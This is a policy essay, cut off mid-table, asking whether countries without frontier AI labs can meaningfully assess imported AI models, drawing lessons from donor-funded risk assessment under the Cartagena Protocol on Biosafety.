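# Can countries without frontier AI labs meaningfully assess imported AI models? Lessons from the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety

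## What does it mean to assess an imported AI model, and why look at biosafety?

An imported AI model is one that a developer builds in one country and people use in another, whether they download it or reach it over the internet. For nearly every government outside the United States and China, all the most capable models are imports. The strongest models open to the public come from a few American companies, above all Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. These companies are called frontier labs because their models are at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. They keep the models on their own computers and sell access. Chinese developers lead in open-weight models, which anyone can download and run because their parameters (the numbers a model learns in training, also called weights) are public. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts both groups on one scale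 of test scores as of 3 December 2026. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 337, a level that an earlier Claude model had reached 93 days before. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and trailed by 177 days.

The governments that use these products without building them differ widely in wealth and technical means. Japan leads a project on AI safety for the G7. Singapore tests models on its own platform, and Canada publishes advice for other evaluators on reporting their results. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues found in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) that Kenya, a lower-middle-income country, has a permanent evaluation team but no documented computing equipment set aside for it. All four countries have an AI safety institute, a public body whose job is to test advanced AI models. They belong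 to an international network of such institutes that began in 2024, along with Australia, France, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. Germany, Brazil, Israel and China have since set up institutes too.

One reason for a country to assess these models itself is that governments do not want to depend on the companies' own claims or on classified US government assessments, according to a commentary by Marta Granados Hernández for CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic affairs. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*, from the AI Security Institute, the British member of the network, gives another reason: developers build and sell these systems across borders, languages and industries, so evaluation has to spread as widely as the products do.

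There is a reasonable case against every country doing its own testing. Granados Hernández warned that companies could face overlapping and confusing regimes if each government develops its own standards, and said that London is for now the best place for an independent appraisal. This argument is persuasive for questions whose answers don't depend on where the user lives, such as whether a model can find flaws in widely used software. It is much weaker for questions about how a model answers a nurse in Kiswahili, because a test in English gives little evidence of whether those answers are good or bad.

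### What an evaluation involves

An AI evaluation tests a model to find out what it can do, how it behaves and what risks it poses. Suppose a health ministry wants to know whether a foreign chatbot gives dangerous advice about medicines in Kiswahili. Its staff write several hundred questions and decide in advance what counts as a dangerous answer. They ask the model each question more than once, because its answers can vary. They then score the answers by hand or with a second model, and read the failures to see whether they come from the model or from a flaw in the test.

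Much of the value of such work lies in the records, because without them nobody can repeat the test, including the people who ran it. *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models*, a page from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources on the network's shared guidance, advises evaluators to keep documented versions of their test code, to record the exact model, settings, prompts and scoring methods, and to check detailed results for errors.

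The chatbot example is an automated evaluation, the cheapest and most common type, but other methods are more demanding. In red-teaming, testers try to provoke a model into harmful behaviour. An agentic evaluation gives the model a task with many steps and lets it use tools such as a web browser. Propensity evaluations measure what a model tends to do when it has a choice, which can differ from what it is able to do. Human uplift studies compare people who have a model's help with people who do not. The network's guidance covers only automated evaluations that use existing tests. It does not explain how to build a new test or interpret a result, and a ministry with a question about its own language or clinics would need help with both.

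Every kind of evaluation also needs what Adan and colleagues call evaluation infrastructure: computing power, access to the model, test data, software for running and scoring tests, and the funding and agreements that keep these available. Of these, the developer most directly controls access to the model.

### Three levels of access

The lowest level is access through an API, which lets the evaluator send text to a model on its developer's computers and receive text back. Anyone with an account and a budget can begin quickly, and this may be enough for the health ministry's question. But the evaluator sees only inputs and outputs. If a model declines to explain how to make a poison, the refusal alone does not show whether the model lacks the knowledge or is withholding it, and the difference matters if a cleverer prompt could draw it out. The developer also sets the price and terms of use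 and decides when to change or retire the model. Adan and colleagues draw on earlier research to argue that API access is not enough to test many safety properties rigorously. They add that researchers who probe models risk losing their accounts or facing legal threats.

Downloaded weights remove most of those limits. The evaluator holds a copy that does not change and, without anyone's permission, can run it as often as the hardware allows, inspect its internal workings, and retrain it to see whether its safeguards survive. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, described Moonshot AI's plan to release the weights of Kimi K3, an earlier model in the same family as the current leader, so that other organisations could host and modify it themselves. Moonshot had stopped taking new subscribers three days after the launch in July 2026 because demand exceeded its computing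 capacity, which gives some idea of the hardware that models of this size need when many people use them. A government that wants to run such a model must buy or rent suitable computers.

The other drawback of testing open-weight models is that they are weaker than the best closed models. Estimates of the gap vary with the measure. In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI put the average lag since January at four months on its general capability index. Britain's AI Security Institute compared models on cybersecurity tasks and found that two recent Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 it had measured a gap of six to ten months. Raschka's estimate for Kimi K3.1 Pro is lower, at about three months, though he cautions that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with models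 they kept private. By any of these measures, a country that tests the best open-weight model learns roughly what closed models could do several months earlier.

Developers can also choose to grant access beyond these two levels, such as a look at the internals of a closed model or the use of a version that is not yet on sale. Britain's institute has such agreements with OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. According to CEPA, when Anthropic held back Claude Mythos as too dangerous to release, the institute was the only body outside the United States with access to judge its safety, and it published an evaluation within a week. Early access has a practical advantage over the other levels because the developer can still change the product. The institute found more than a dozen vulnerabilities in GPT-5 that could have helped users develop biological weapons, and OpenAI fixed them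 all before releasing the model in 2025. But this access depends on the goodwill of the labs, since the institute has no legal power to compel them, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri note in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026).

### Four conditions for a meaningful assessment

Any kind of access lets a government take part in testing, but it does not make the resulting judgement the government's own. Adan and colleagues define independent evaluation by three necessary conditions.

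One is free judgement, which means that evaluators choose their methods, interpret their results and publish them without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies the infrastructure. The supplier's influence is easy to overlook. An institute that has no ties to the developer may still soften a report because a cloud provider has lent it computers.

Evaluators must also be able to run the tests and repeat them. A team that receives a table of scores from abroad can check the arithmetic, but it cannot retest the model if the developer disputes a finding or someone finds a scoring error.

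The remaining condition in their definition is continuity, the institutional means to keep assessing over time. This is unusually hard to meet for AI models because new versions come out so quickly. According to the dates in Raschka's comparison, Anthropic went from Claude Fable 5 to 5.1 to 5.2 in about six months of 2026. A team funded for one thorough study of Fable 5 in June would have had no result for the model that led the field in December.

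An evaluator may meet some of these conditions but not others. Adan and colleagues point out that an evaluator may publish freely while its infrastructure is precarious. Another may have plenty of computers but face restrictions on what it can study or say.

Their definition concerns the evaluator, who may be a university group with no public duties. A government assesses a product to decide something about it, so its assessment must meet a fourth condition, that the result can change a decision. The decision might be whether a hospital service buys the model, what limits apply to its use in schools, or whether a regulator warns the public. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from the Canadian member of the network, treats good reporting as a prerequisite for informed decisions and meaningful oversight. Clear reporting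 is necessary, but a report achieves little if it reaches a ministry after the contract is signed, or if no official has the authority to act on it. An assessment can also change a decision without legal force. Britain's institute cannot impose decisions on companies, but its findings on GPT-5 led OpenAI to change the model.

A country assesses an imported model meaningfully when it meets all four conditions: free judgement, the ability to run and repeat tests, continuity, and a result that can change a decision. Each is a matter of degree, and none requires a country to build a frontier model or run every test itself. A country with a small team could meet them for a narrow set of questions. A rich country could still fail them if it lent its staff to other people's projects.

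### The Cartagena Protocol

Many governments have spent more than two decades trying to make similar judgements about another import, genetically modified organisms. The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety is a treaty under the Convention on Biological Diversity, the main international agreement on protecting living nature. It deals with living modified organisms (LMOs), which are living organisms with a new combination of genetic material created through modern biotechnology. A maize plant that carries a bacterial gene is an LMO, and so are its seeds, but flour made from the maize is not, because it is no longer alive.

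Governments adopted the Protocol in Montreal on 29 January 2000, and it entered into force on 11 September 2003. The preamble to the *Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety to the Convention on Biological Diversity* (Secretariat of the Convention on Biological Diversity, 2000) acknowledges that many countries, particularly developing ones, have limited capabilities to cope with the risks of living modified organisms (LMOs). The treaty therefore started from the same difficulty that governments now face with imported AI, where the product comes from a technically advanced industry abroad and the importing state knows less about it than the seller does.

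The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Parties to the Cartagena Protocol and its Supplementary Protocol* lists 173 Parties, or members. Kenya joined early, ratifying in January 2002. Of the ten members of the AI network, Kenya, Japan, South Korea, France, the United Kingdom and the European Union are Parties. Canada signed in 2001 but never ratified, and Singapore, Australia and the United States did not sign. The Protocol's history is therefore most informative about countries in Kenya's position, which took on the duty to assess risks and received outside help to fulfil it, and less so about a wealthy state such as Singapore.

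At the centre of the treaty is a procedure with the name of advance informed agreement. Before the first shipment of an LMO that someone intends to release into the environment of the importing country, the exporting side must send a written notification to that country's competent authority. The notification describes the organism, the genetic change and the intended use. It also gives the organism's legal status in the exporting country and includes an existing risk assessment. From the day the notification arrives, a timetable runs:

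- Within 90 days the importing country acknowledges receipt and states whether it will follow its own law or the Protocol's procedure. It also tells the notifier whether the shipment must wait for written consent or may go ahead after at least 90 further days without it.
- Within 270 days of receipt, where written consent is necessary, the country approves the import with or without conditions, prohibits it, asks for more information, or extends the deadline by a fixed period. Time spent waiting for more information does not count.

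The country must give reasons for any decision other than unconditional approval. Missing either deadline does not count as consent. The Protocol allows the country to act without scientific certainty to avoid or reduce possible harm. The country may also reopen a decision at any time based on new scientific information, and an exporter may ask it to do so if circumstances have changed.

The procedure covers only organisms meant for release into the environment, such as seed for planting. Organisms meant for direct use as food or feed, or for processing, fall under a lighter procedure. This applies to modified maize kernels shipped to a mill, even if they would grow when planted. A government that approves such a crop for its own market informs the others within fifteen days through the Biosafety Clearing-House, an online exchange that the Protocol set up. Each importing country may then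 decide under its domestic law. Governments also use the Clearing-House to post their biosafety laws, their decisions on LMOs and summaries of their risk assessments, so an official in one country can see what others concluded about the same organism.

Advance informed agreement met one of the four conditions, at least for seed, because the result of an importing country's assessment could change a decision. The law required that the product not be imported until the country had decided. The country could also reopen its decision, which presupposed an authority that would still exist years later. But a treaty could not by itself provide the scientists, laboratories and budgets needed for a sound decision.

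### How a risk assessment works: one maize variety

The answer has to be based on a risk assessment, a structured judgement of the harm that an LMO might do. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Annex III. Risk Assessment* sets out the method, and an imaginary case shows what the method requires of an importing country. A foreign company wants to sell maize seed to farmers in East Africa. A gene from a soil bacterium makes this maize produce a protein that kills stem-boring caterpillars.

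Assessors begin by identifying hazards. They list what is new about the plant, in its genes and visible traits, and ask what harm each new feature might do to biological diversity or human health. The protein might kill harmless or useful insects as well as the pest. Pollen might carry the new gene into traditional varieties on neighbouring farms. Throughout, they compare the plant with its unmodified parent. Ordinary maize sheds pollen too, so the concern is what the added gene might do once it spreads, not the spread of pollen itself.

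Assessors next estimate the likelihood of harm, which depends on exposure in the place where farmers will grow the crop. They need to know how much of the protein is in the pollen and leaves, which insects feed in or beside the fields, and whether those insects are there when the maize flowers. They also need to know whether farmers save seed for the next season and exchange it with neighbours. Annex III calls for information on the receiving environment and on centres of origin, the regions where a crop first arose, because the same plant can pose different risks in different places. In Mexico, where maize originated and wild relatives still grow, assessors would have to consider whether the gene could pass into wild plants. In East Africa, they would give more attention to farmers' own varieties.

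The assessors then evaluate how serious each harm would be if it occurred. Killing some caterpillars of a common moth may matter little compared with losing an insect that pollinates other crops. A gene that had spread through saved seed could be hard to remove.

Assessors combine likelihood and consequences into an estimate of overall risk. Annex III gives no formula or numerical threshold for this, so they must justify how they weigh a likely but minor harm against an unlikely but serious one. Two competent teams could therefore reach different estimates from the same file.

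The last step is a recommendation on whether the risk is acceptable or manageable. The team might accept the maize on condition that farmers plant some ordinary maize nearby, which slows the evolution of resistant pests, and that inspectors monitor insects for several seasons. If the level of risk is still uncertain, the team can ask for more information, propose measures to manage the risk, or have the crop monitored after release. Under Annex III, a lack of knowledge should not be read as evidence of danger, safety or acceptable risk. Each case also needs a separate assessment, because the answers depend on the organism, its use and the place.

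In this example, the company holds most of the facts the assessors need about the inserted gene and the protein. The assessors can get facts about local insects, seed exchange and farming practice from the importing country, but only if someone there has the time and training to collect them.

### Outside help and three possible weaknesses

The Protocol committed its Parties to cooperate in building up that expertise in developing countries. Most of the organised support came through the Global Environment Facility (GEF), an international fund that serves as the Protocol's financial mechanism. According to its *Evaluation of GEF's Support to the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety* (2005), the fund began this support in 1997, before the treaty existed, with a pilot phase in 18 countries. In 2000 it approved a global project to help up to 100 countries draw up national biosafety frameworks, which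 set out a country's policy, laws, administration and technical procedures for deciding on LMOs. A further 12 countries received support to implement such frameworks. By 2005 the programme had reached 142 countries. Few attempts to help governments judge a foreign technology have been as broad or left as long a record, which is the main reason to study this one alongside AI.

Three features of this system could have hindered meaningful assessment. The first is dependence on donors. Foreign donors funded the frameworks through fixed-length projects, initially 18 months long, which raises the question of who paid the assessors afterwards.

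Standard frameworks and dossiers are another. The United Nations Environment Programme, which ran the global project, supplied a toolkit that served as the countries' primary guidance. The Protocol prescribes the headings of the dossier, the file of data and argument that an applicant submits. Templates save a small office from having to invent a procedure, but they may also fix in advance which questions it asks, which matters for free judgement.

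The third feature is reliance on developer data, meaning test results that the product's developer produced or paid for. The exporting side supplies the notification and declares that its contents are correct, and the importing country may require the exporter to carry out and pay for the risk assessment. The importing country's authority can read the company's experiments closely and ask for more, but it may have no laboratory or field station in which to repeat them.

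## Did donor projects build risk assessment that lasted?

Donor projects built lasting risk assessment in only some countries, mainly those that already had scientists and regulators working on modified crops. In many others, the projects left a draft law, a few trained officials and a plan for a committee that the government could not easily staff. Dependence on donors is one possible cause, but the projects were also short, companies submitted few applications, and national budgets often did not cover the costs.

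### Where the money went

The GEF started by putting $2.7 million into the 1997 pilot, which gave each of the 18 countries about $100,000 and paid for regional seminars. UNEP planned 12 months for each national project but had to extend them all to 18 months. Even then, most countries ran out of time to pass the laws they had drafted. The pilot's evaluator called for realistic timetables and for regional centres of expertise that several countries could share. The GEF later funded many more national projects but did not take up the idea of regional centres.

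The larger programme followed a strategy that the council of the Global Environment Facility (GEF) approved in May 2000, within four months of the Protocol's adoption. The strategy aimed to coordinate donors, encourage neighbouring countries to share information, and help countries set up national biosafety frameworks, including the capacity to assess risks. By late 2005 the GEF had allocated $59.4 million to biosafety, about 55% of all recorded donor funding for it.

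| Purpose of the GEF's money, 1997–2005 | Countries | US$ million |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 18 | 2.7 |
| Drafting national frameworks (with two later extensions) | 130 | 33.9 |
| Putting frameworks into practice | 12 | 9.2 |
| Joining the Biosafety Clearing-House | 139 | 13.5 |

Countries drafting a framework received $145,000 on average and added about $75,000 of their own. The 12 countries putting one into practice each received between $500,000 and $1 million, typically over three years. Most governments therefore had help writing a plan, but very few had help carrying it out. The imbalance persisted. According to a Convention on Biological Diversity paper for the Parties' 2012 meeting, more than 120 countries had received assistance with a first draft, and significantly fewer had received support for implementation.

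### An 18-month plan for a 28-month job

In 2005 the GEF's evaluation office sent a team of seven to find out what the money had achieved. Pairs of evaluators spent a week in each of 11 countries, typically interviewing 20 to 40 people. The team also telephoned people in eight more countries and reviewed the 38 frameworks that were complete by June of that year. The office was judging its own fund's spending, so its criticisms are more credible than its praise. Its ratings are often based on only a few countries, and many of the projects were still running at the time.

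The framework project followed the same pattern in every country. The government named an agency to run it, hired a full-time coordinator, and formed a committee of ministries. The committee usually included one or two outsiders from universities, the biotechnology industry, or consumer and farmer associations, but rarely from campaign groups. Each country spent the first six months listing its uses of biotechnology, its relevant laws and its experts, the next six on analysis and consultation, and the last six drafting the policy, the legal instruments and the procedures for risk assessment.

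Only three countries finished within 18 months. Those that had finished by August 2005 took 28 months on average, and the African countries among them took 32. The evaluators expected the final average for all countries to be 28 to 30 months. The planners had reason to expect delays, since the pilot had already overrun by half. As the delays grew, the project lowered its measure of success from having laws, regulations or guidelines in place to having a completed draft.

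UNEP also provided little supervision. At one point a single coordinator was responsible for 39 countries, although not all had active projects at once. By August 2005 UNEP's staff had never visited 23 of the countries and had visited 62 only once. They gave most of their advice by e-mail and telephone or at regional workshops. This worked well for governments that already knew what they needed, but badly for those with little or no experience.

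### A few days of training

Judging whether an insect-resistant maize will harm local insects takes practice on real cases. By design, most framework projects gave only a general introduction to risk assessment and left specialist training to the later implementation projects. But those projects usually taught it in workshops of three to five days, which the evaluators thought useful for raising awareness and of minimal value for building lasting ability in an institution. Mexico was an exception and held two-week seminars, sometimes in laboratories. Its project set aside $575,000 for risk assessment alone, compared with $180,000 for all types of training in Kenya's.

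UNEP's regional workshops on risk assessment concentrated on how to write that part of a national framework, and participants did not practise on a case. The organisers deliberately left out, or covered only in part, how to write specific guidelines, monitor a crop after release and use data from other countries. The last gap was serious for importing countries, because much of the evidence in an application comes from abroad.

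Five of the seven countries that rated UNEP's help in building risk-assessment capacity gave it a low mark. They were partly marking it down for something the framework project had never promised. But importing countries still needed people who could assess applications when the project closed. The evaluators found that the structures for risk assessment, usually expert committees, were by then often "just a plan on paper" or still being set up. Burkina Faso had gone further and created a national agency with a legal mandate, but a lack of money and technical staff limited what it could do.

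### The Toolkit

UNEP could not send advisers everywhere, so it wrote a manual, the Toolkit, which was not in the original budget. Staff developed it to answer the questions that national coordinators kept asking, and published it in five modules: starting the project, taking stock, consultation and analysis, the regulatory regime, and administrative systems.

The modules came out between December 2001 and November 2004, too late for many of their readers. The module on the regulatory regime, the first to describe the parts of a national biosafety framework, appeared in September 2004. Seventeen of the 46 countries that had posted a draft framework by July 2005 had finished theirs before that module appeared, although UNEP had circulated earlier versions of the text at workshops.

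Opinions of the Toolkit depended on who was asked. Researchers at the Free University of Amsterdam sent a questionnaire to 500 people in 30 participating countries and received 102 replies. About 79% of the respondents called the Toolkit useful or very useful for their country. Evaluators for the Global Environment Facility (GEF) interviewed a wider range of people in fewer countries and rated its overall usefulness as mostly medium to low. National coordinators in small countries were often doing the work almost alone, and several told the evaluators things like "I wish all projects provided this kind of assistance." Committee members had seen the Toolkit but rarely used it. Only about one in five people answered the questionnaire, so it may well have over-represented those who relied on the Toolkit. According to the GEF's summary of the review, respondents also reported shortages of money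 and staff, and the reviewers recommended fitting the guidance to each country's circumstances.

### Why so many countries wrote a comprehensive law

The evaluators also examined 17 framework reports that contained legislation. Nine of the countries reported having little activity or experience with LMOs. All nine had drafted a comprehensive biosafety law that called for more than one committee, including at least one of LMO specialists. In many cases the committees were supposed to meet every month. Of the eight more experienced countries, five had made narrower changes to their existing laws and agencies.

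An ambitious law can make it harder for a small country to make decisions. If the law requires a scientific committee with certain specialisms to advise on every application, and the government cannot fill the seats, any approval or refusal is open to legal challenge because a compulsory step is missing. Guatemala's draft law, for example, borrowed many organisational provisions from Mexico, which had developed them to coordinate more than 11 government bodies that each had qualified scientists. The evaluators were unsure that the provisions would work without such scientists.

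No rule required a country to write a new law, but officials had several reasons to think one did. The project document listed drafting legal instruments among the activities, though only "as appropriate". The Toolkit acknowledged that countries would take different approaches, but it called the regulatory regime the "central pillar" of a framework and gave all its advice in terms of comprehensive legislation. Most national coordinators had little experience of lawmaking. For a long time, none of UNEP's regional coordinators had a legal background either, and some of them also thought a new law was required. The evaluators add that some agencies may have seen a new law as a way to widen their powers.

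The Protocol offered simpler routes. As an interim measure, a country could adopt by reference Article 10, which sets out the decision procedure for seed and other organisms meant for release. For modified food, feed and grain for processing, it could rely on the general terms of Article 11.6 without a national framework. It could also look up other governments' analyses in the Clearing-House, check how far their standards matched its own, and use what was relevant. It could pass a fuller law once it had something to regulate. These routes would have been a sensible start for countries whose first decision was likely to be about a shipment of food aid. But of the 12 countries that rated their advisers' help with examples of interim measures, 11 rated it low.

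### A better project, and capacity that still faded

The Clearing-House project is a useful comparison because its designers had learned from the framework project. It ran from 2004 to March 2009 and cost $14.9 million, including contributions from other donors. It gave 112 countries training, computer support and advice so that officials could find and post information in the online exchange. The designers surveyed countries' needs beforehand and asked six coordinators from the framework project to criticise the plan. They trained regional advisers, chosen from more than 400 applicants, so that countries would not depend on a small team in Geneva. They also declined to pay for national coordinators' posts, hoping that governments would treat the work as their own.

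Navajas (2009), in *Terminal Evaluation of project GF/6010-04-02 (4771) GFL/2328-2716-4771*, judged the project's performance very satisfactory and its training materials excellent, but saw little progress in sustaining countries' capacities. Many countries had no working biosafety system in which officials could use what they had learned. Momentum tended to lapse when support ended, institutional memory gradually declined, and the network of regional advisers was breaking up. Navajas concluded that implementation of the Protocol in most developing countries was "project-driven" and would stay that way for the foreseeable future.

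That conclusion is based on visits to five countries, interviews and documents, because few national coordinators answered a questionnaire. The project also taught people to use a database, which is much easier than assessing ecological risk. If the easier skill faded because people didn't use it, there is little reason to think the harder one survived in the same offices.

Donors kept trying to put plans into practice. Six years after the GEF's strategy, another GEF-funded project, which UNEP ran from 2006 to 2014, still aimed to develop the capacities for "functional, workable and transparent" national frameworks.

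### What governments have reported since

Parties to the Protocol file national reports every few years, which make it possible to track what happened after the early projects closed. Governments are reporting on themselves, so the figures are probably too favorable.

The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Analysis of Information for the Assessment and Review of the Effectiveness* (2020), the main evidence for the Protocol's fourth assessment, compares Parties' progress over time. By then 55% of Parties said they had all the necessary legal and administrative measures, 8 percentage points more than at the baseline of about 2012. The comparison includes only Parties that supplied data both times. If the governments that stopped reporting were further behind, the 2020 figures overstate how well the membership as a whole was doing. Every Party in the group of Western European and other developed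 countries had full measures in place, compared with 30% in Africa and 8% in Latin America and the Caribbean.

| What Parties reported in the fourth round | Share | Change from baseline (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent staff for biosafety | 94% | +8 |
| Enough staff | 47% | no earlier figure |
| Predictable and reliable funding | 35% | −7 |
| Such funding at least to some extent | 49% | +7 |
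| Carried out risk assessments under the Protocol | 61% | +9 |
| Received a notification for release into the environment | 21% | −13 |
| Took a decision on such a notification | 19% | −14 |

Some of these changes reflect new wording on the form. The earlier form did not include the answer "to some extent", so the fall in reports of fully reliable funding may partly come from governments choosing a more accurate answer. The question about notifications earlier covered any period, but the new version covered only the years since the last report.

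The staffing figure is the best evidence that something lasted. The Parties welcomed it in a decision of the Convention on Biological Diversity, which noted that almost all of them had permanent staff for biosafety. Permanent staff can answer letters, keep files and remember why they turned down an application. This contributes to continuity, one of the conditions for a meaningful assessment. But the figure covers staff who administer biosafety, whether or not they can assess a crop, and fewer than half of Parties thought they had enough of them.

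Risk assessment grew unevenly across regions. The share of Parties that carried out assessments rose by 36 percentage points in Central and Eastern Europe and by 22 in Asia and the Pacific, did not change in Africa, and fell by 15 in Latin America and the Caribbean. Among the Parties that did any, a quarter completed 100 or more during the reporting period and 29% completed fewer than ten, so experience was building up in a limited number of offices. In Africa, 97% of Parties wanted more guidance on specific topics in risk assessment, and no Party there or in Latin America and the Caribbean said that its need for capacity-building had been met.

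Governments made clearer progress in publishing risk assessments. In January 2012 the Clearing-House held 514 risk assessments for 650 decisions on LMOs. By January 2020 it held 2,055 for 2,134 decisions, so nearly every decision there had an assessment that officials in other countries could read.

### The 2026 review

The fifth round of national reports was due on 28 February 2026, and 119 Parties (69%) met the deadline. By June, 135 (78%) had reported. In the previous round, only 99 of 171 Parties (58%) had filed a complete report by the January 2020 cut-off. Donors contributed to the improvement. The GEF paid for a project that helped eligible governments prepare their reports and ran regional workshops on drafting them.

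Countries that reported better did not necessarily adopt better laws. In June 2026, the Protocol's compliance committee acknowledged "only limited progress" on the basic duty to adopt legal and administrative measures, according to the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Report of the Compliance Committee under the Cartagena Protocol* (2026). The committee was following 18 countries that had submitted plans to meet this duty. Eight others had not submitted a plan when asked, though two of them now reported partial measures.

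Several countries on these lists also appear in the GEF's 2005 evaluation. Some two decades later, Morocco, which the evaluators had visited, and Botswana and Lebanon, which they had telephoned, were still working through plans to put the necessary measures in place. So was Samoa, which had completed a draft framework with legislation by 2005. The Bahamas, another of the 11 countries visited, had not answered repeated requests for a plan. Help with a framework had still not given these countries the legal basis for a decision.

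The committee attributed this partly to limited financial support for legislation, but it also called for political will and recognised that technical staff can draft a law without controlling whether it passes. The committee's pressure had helped in some countries. Kyrgyzstan, one of the 18, reported that it had adopted a biosafety law, and the committee welcomed progress in Burundi, Guinea and Morocco.

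The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Fifth assessment and review of the effectiveness of the Cartagena Protocol* also tracks whether Parties have adequate resources for biosafety from their national budgets. Earlier rounds did not track this, and the assessment gives no baseline for it. Almost three decades after the first grants, there was still no earlier figure for judging whether governments were taking over the cost. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *28th Meeting of the CBD Subsidiary Body on Scientific, Technical, and Technological* (2026) recorded that a subsidiary body of the Convention adopted a recommendation on the Protocol's implementation in Nairobi in August 2026. The body's recommendations were due to go to the governments' meeting in Yerevan that October.

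### Where the projects did help

The GEF's evaluators credited the projects with speeding up ratification. Thirty-eight countries had not joined the Protocol when their framework projects began. By 2005, 26 of the 31 that had finished their projects were members, compared with four of the seven still working on theirs. The projects may have helped, but countries outside the Protocol had to declare that they intended to ratify before they could receive the money, so this group was already inclined to join. The Protocol took 43 months to reach 50 members, which was faster than the treaty on trade in endangered species but slower than the agreements on the ozone layer (27 months) and on persistent organic pollutants (36 months).

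National laws were also slow to follow the endangered species treaty. Three decades after governments adopted it, only 41% of its members fully met its requirements for national legislation. Poor countries often take a long time to turn environmental treaties into law, and biosafety law is more technical than most. In some countries, the committee that had guided the GEF project became the permanent national biosafety committee, the kind of lasting institution the donors wanted.

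The evaluators judged that the countries with the most capacity at the start had made the most progress towards implementing the Protocol. They rated progress as high in six of 17 countries, medium in four and low in seven. India, Mexico and Cuba all had substantial expertise and experience of releasing modified crops before their implementation projects began, so they could use the money to fill particular gaps. India bought laboratory equipment to detect modified material, Mexico trained field officials and improved coordination between agencies, and Cuba trained inspectors and drafted the standards they would apply. The Global Environment Facility (2006) acknowledged in a summary that its support had served countries with little prior experience less well.

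### Was donor money the problem?

The success of India, Mexico and Cuba suggests that foreign funding does not by itself prevent a country from building a sound system. The evidence is otherwise limited because nearly every developing country in the Protocol took part in the GEF's programme, leaving no comparable group that did not.

The evaluators also did not find that donors pushed countries towards accepting or rejecting modified crops. Advocates and opponents of biotechnology both accused UNEP of bias, often over the same workshops or parts of the Toolkit, and the evaluators took this as a sign of balance. Complaints from both sides are weak evidence of neutrality, but the evaluators reported no pressure over any particular decision. Donors influenced countries' judgement less directly. They offered every country almost the same activities, committees and guidance, and many inexperienced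 governments ended up with institutions that did not suit them.

Donors also decided when funding ended. The evaluators warned of "significant discontinuities" in the work between one grant and the next. Other donors supplied about 45% of recorded funding, with little coordination between them, so a government could lose part of its programme through a decision it had no say in. The 2025 closure of USAID, the American aid agency, which had funded biosafety programmes in Africa and Asia, is an extreme example. A country that relied on such a programme for training or salaries would have had to replace the money or do without.

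Eighteen months was too short for a project to draft a framework, let alone train an assessor, and in 2006 the GEF's evaluation office recommended longer and more systematic training. But more time alone would not have been enough. The Clearing-House project lasted five years and was better designed, yet the capacity it built still faded in countries that had no use for it.

Lack of use may be the most important cause. Namibia's project trained inspectors and gave them model procedures, but the system had no applications to process. UNEP's staff knew of two countries with complete, comprehensive frameworks in the same position, and the evaluators thought officials there might need retraining if an application ever came. Indian officials, by contrast, had plenty of cases to learn from. Companies and researchers submitted fewer than ten applications in 2003, 30 the next year and well over 200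 for field trials in the first part of 2005. But India also had far more scientists and its own biotechnology industry, which makes the comparison less reliable. The national reports also suggest that many systems got little use, since only 15 of the Parties in the fourth assessment's comparison took a decision on releasing an imported LMO into the environment during the reporting period.

Low demand also helps explain weak domestic budgets, since a finance ministry has little reason to fund a scientific committee with no decisions to make. In the fourth round, 58% of Parties said they had a mechanism for funding their biosafety measures and another 23% had one to some extent, but having a mechanism does not guarantee enough funding. The number of Parties that had raised funds beyond their regular budgets fell by 13 from the baseline, to 31.

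The evaluators thought countries could get round this problem by assigning modified crops as an extra duty to officials who already assessed other risks, such as plant diseases, unsafe food or the environmental effects of construction. Most countries had such officials, and specialists could have helped them when an application arrived, but few projects had explored this option. A plant health inspector who spends most of the year checking imported seed for pests keeps a salary and a working knowledge of crops, even if no company applies to import modified crops.

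## Whose data did biosafety regulators rely on?

Biosafety regulators relied mostly on data from the company seeking approval. The Cartagena Protocol allows this, and few importing countries could have afforded anything else. Regulators can still reach a sound decision if they read the company's studies critically, add what they know about local conditions and insist on answers to their questions. South Africa has more scientists and more experience with genetically modified crops than most parties to the Protocol, but its record suggests that even well-equipped regulators find this difficult.

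### Who does the assessment, and who pays

Under Article 15 of the Protocol, the importing country must ensure that someone carries out a risk assessment before it decides on a first import of seed. It may require the exporter to do the assessment, and it may require the notifier, the party that submitted the application, to pay for it. These are separate choices, so a government could charge the company and still choose the laboratory itself. The assessment must draw on the notification and other available scientific evidence, which gives officials grounds to consult published research or a local university's insect surveys as well as the company's file.

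Leaving the studies to the applicant is the obvious choice for a poor country. In 2011 the consultancy Phillips McDougall, working for the trade association CropLife International, estimated that meeting regulatory requirements for a new crop trait cost about $35 million on average. That is about 240 times the average GEF grant for drafting a national biosafety framework.

Annex I lists 15 items that the notification must contain. Some are administrative, such as names, addresses, quantities and shipping dates. The scientific items cover the parent plant, the organism that supplied the new gene, the genetic change, the technique used to make it, and the resulting traits. The exporter must also provide its existing risk assessment and report the results of any notifications it made to other governments.

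Most of this list concerns the organism. The exporter must describe habitats where the organism could persist and, if known, the crop's centres of origin, but nothing on the list covers the importing country's pests, diets or farming practices. Assessors need that information to apply Annex III, so they must ask the company for it or find it locally.

Article 21 lets the notifier mark information as confidential and requires the importing country to protect it. Officials can ask for a justification. If they reject it, they must tell the notifier and offer a consultation and an internal review before disclosing anything. Four things can never be confidential: the notifier's name and address, a general description of the organism, a summary of the risk assessment, and plans for responding to an emergency. The full studies are not on that list, so a company can ask a government to withhold the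 details that an outside scientist would need to check its conclusions.

### What a dossier contains

A dossier for a modified maize usually runs to hundreds of pages or more, but its main parts are predictable.

| Part | What the company does | What the importing country still has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular data | Locates the inserted DNA, counts the copies and checks that later generations inherit it | Very little, because the insert is the same everywhere |
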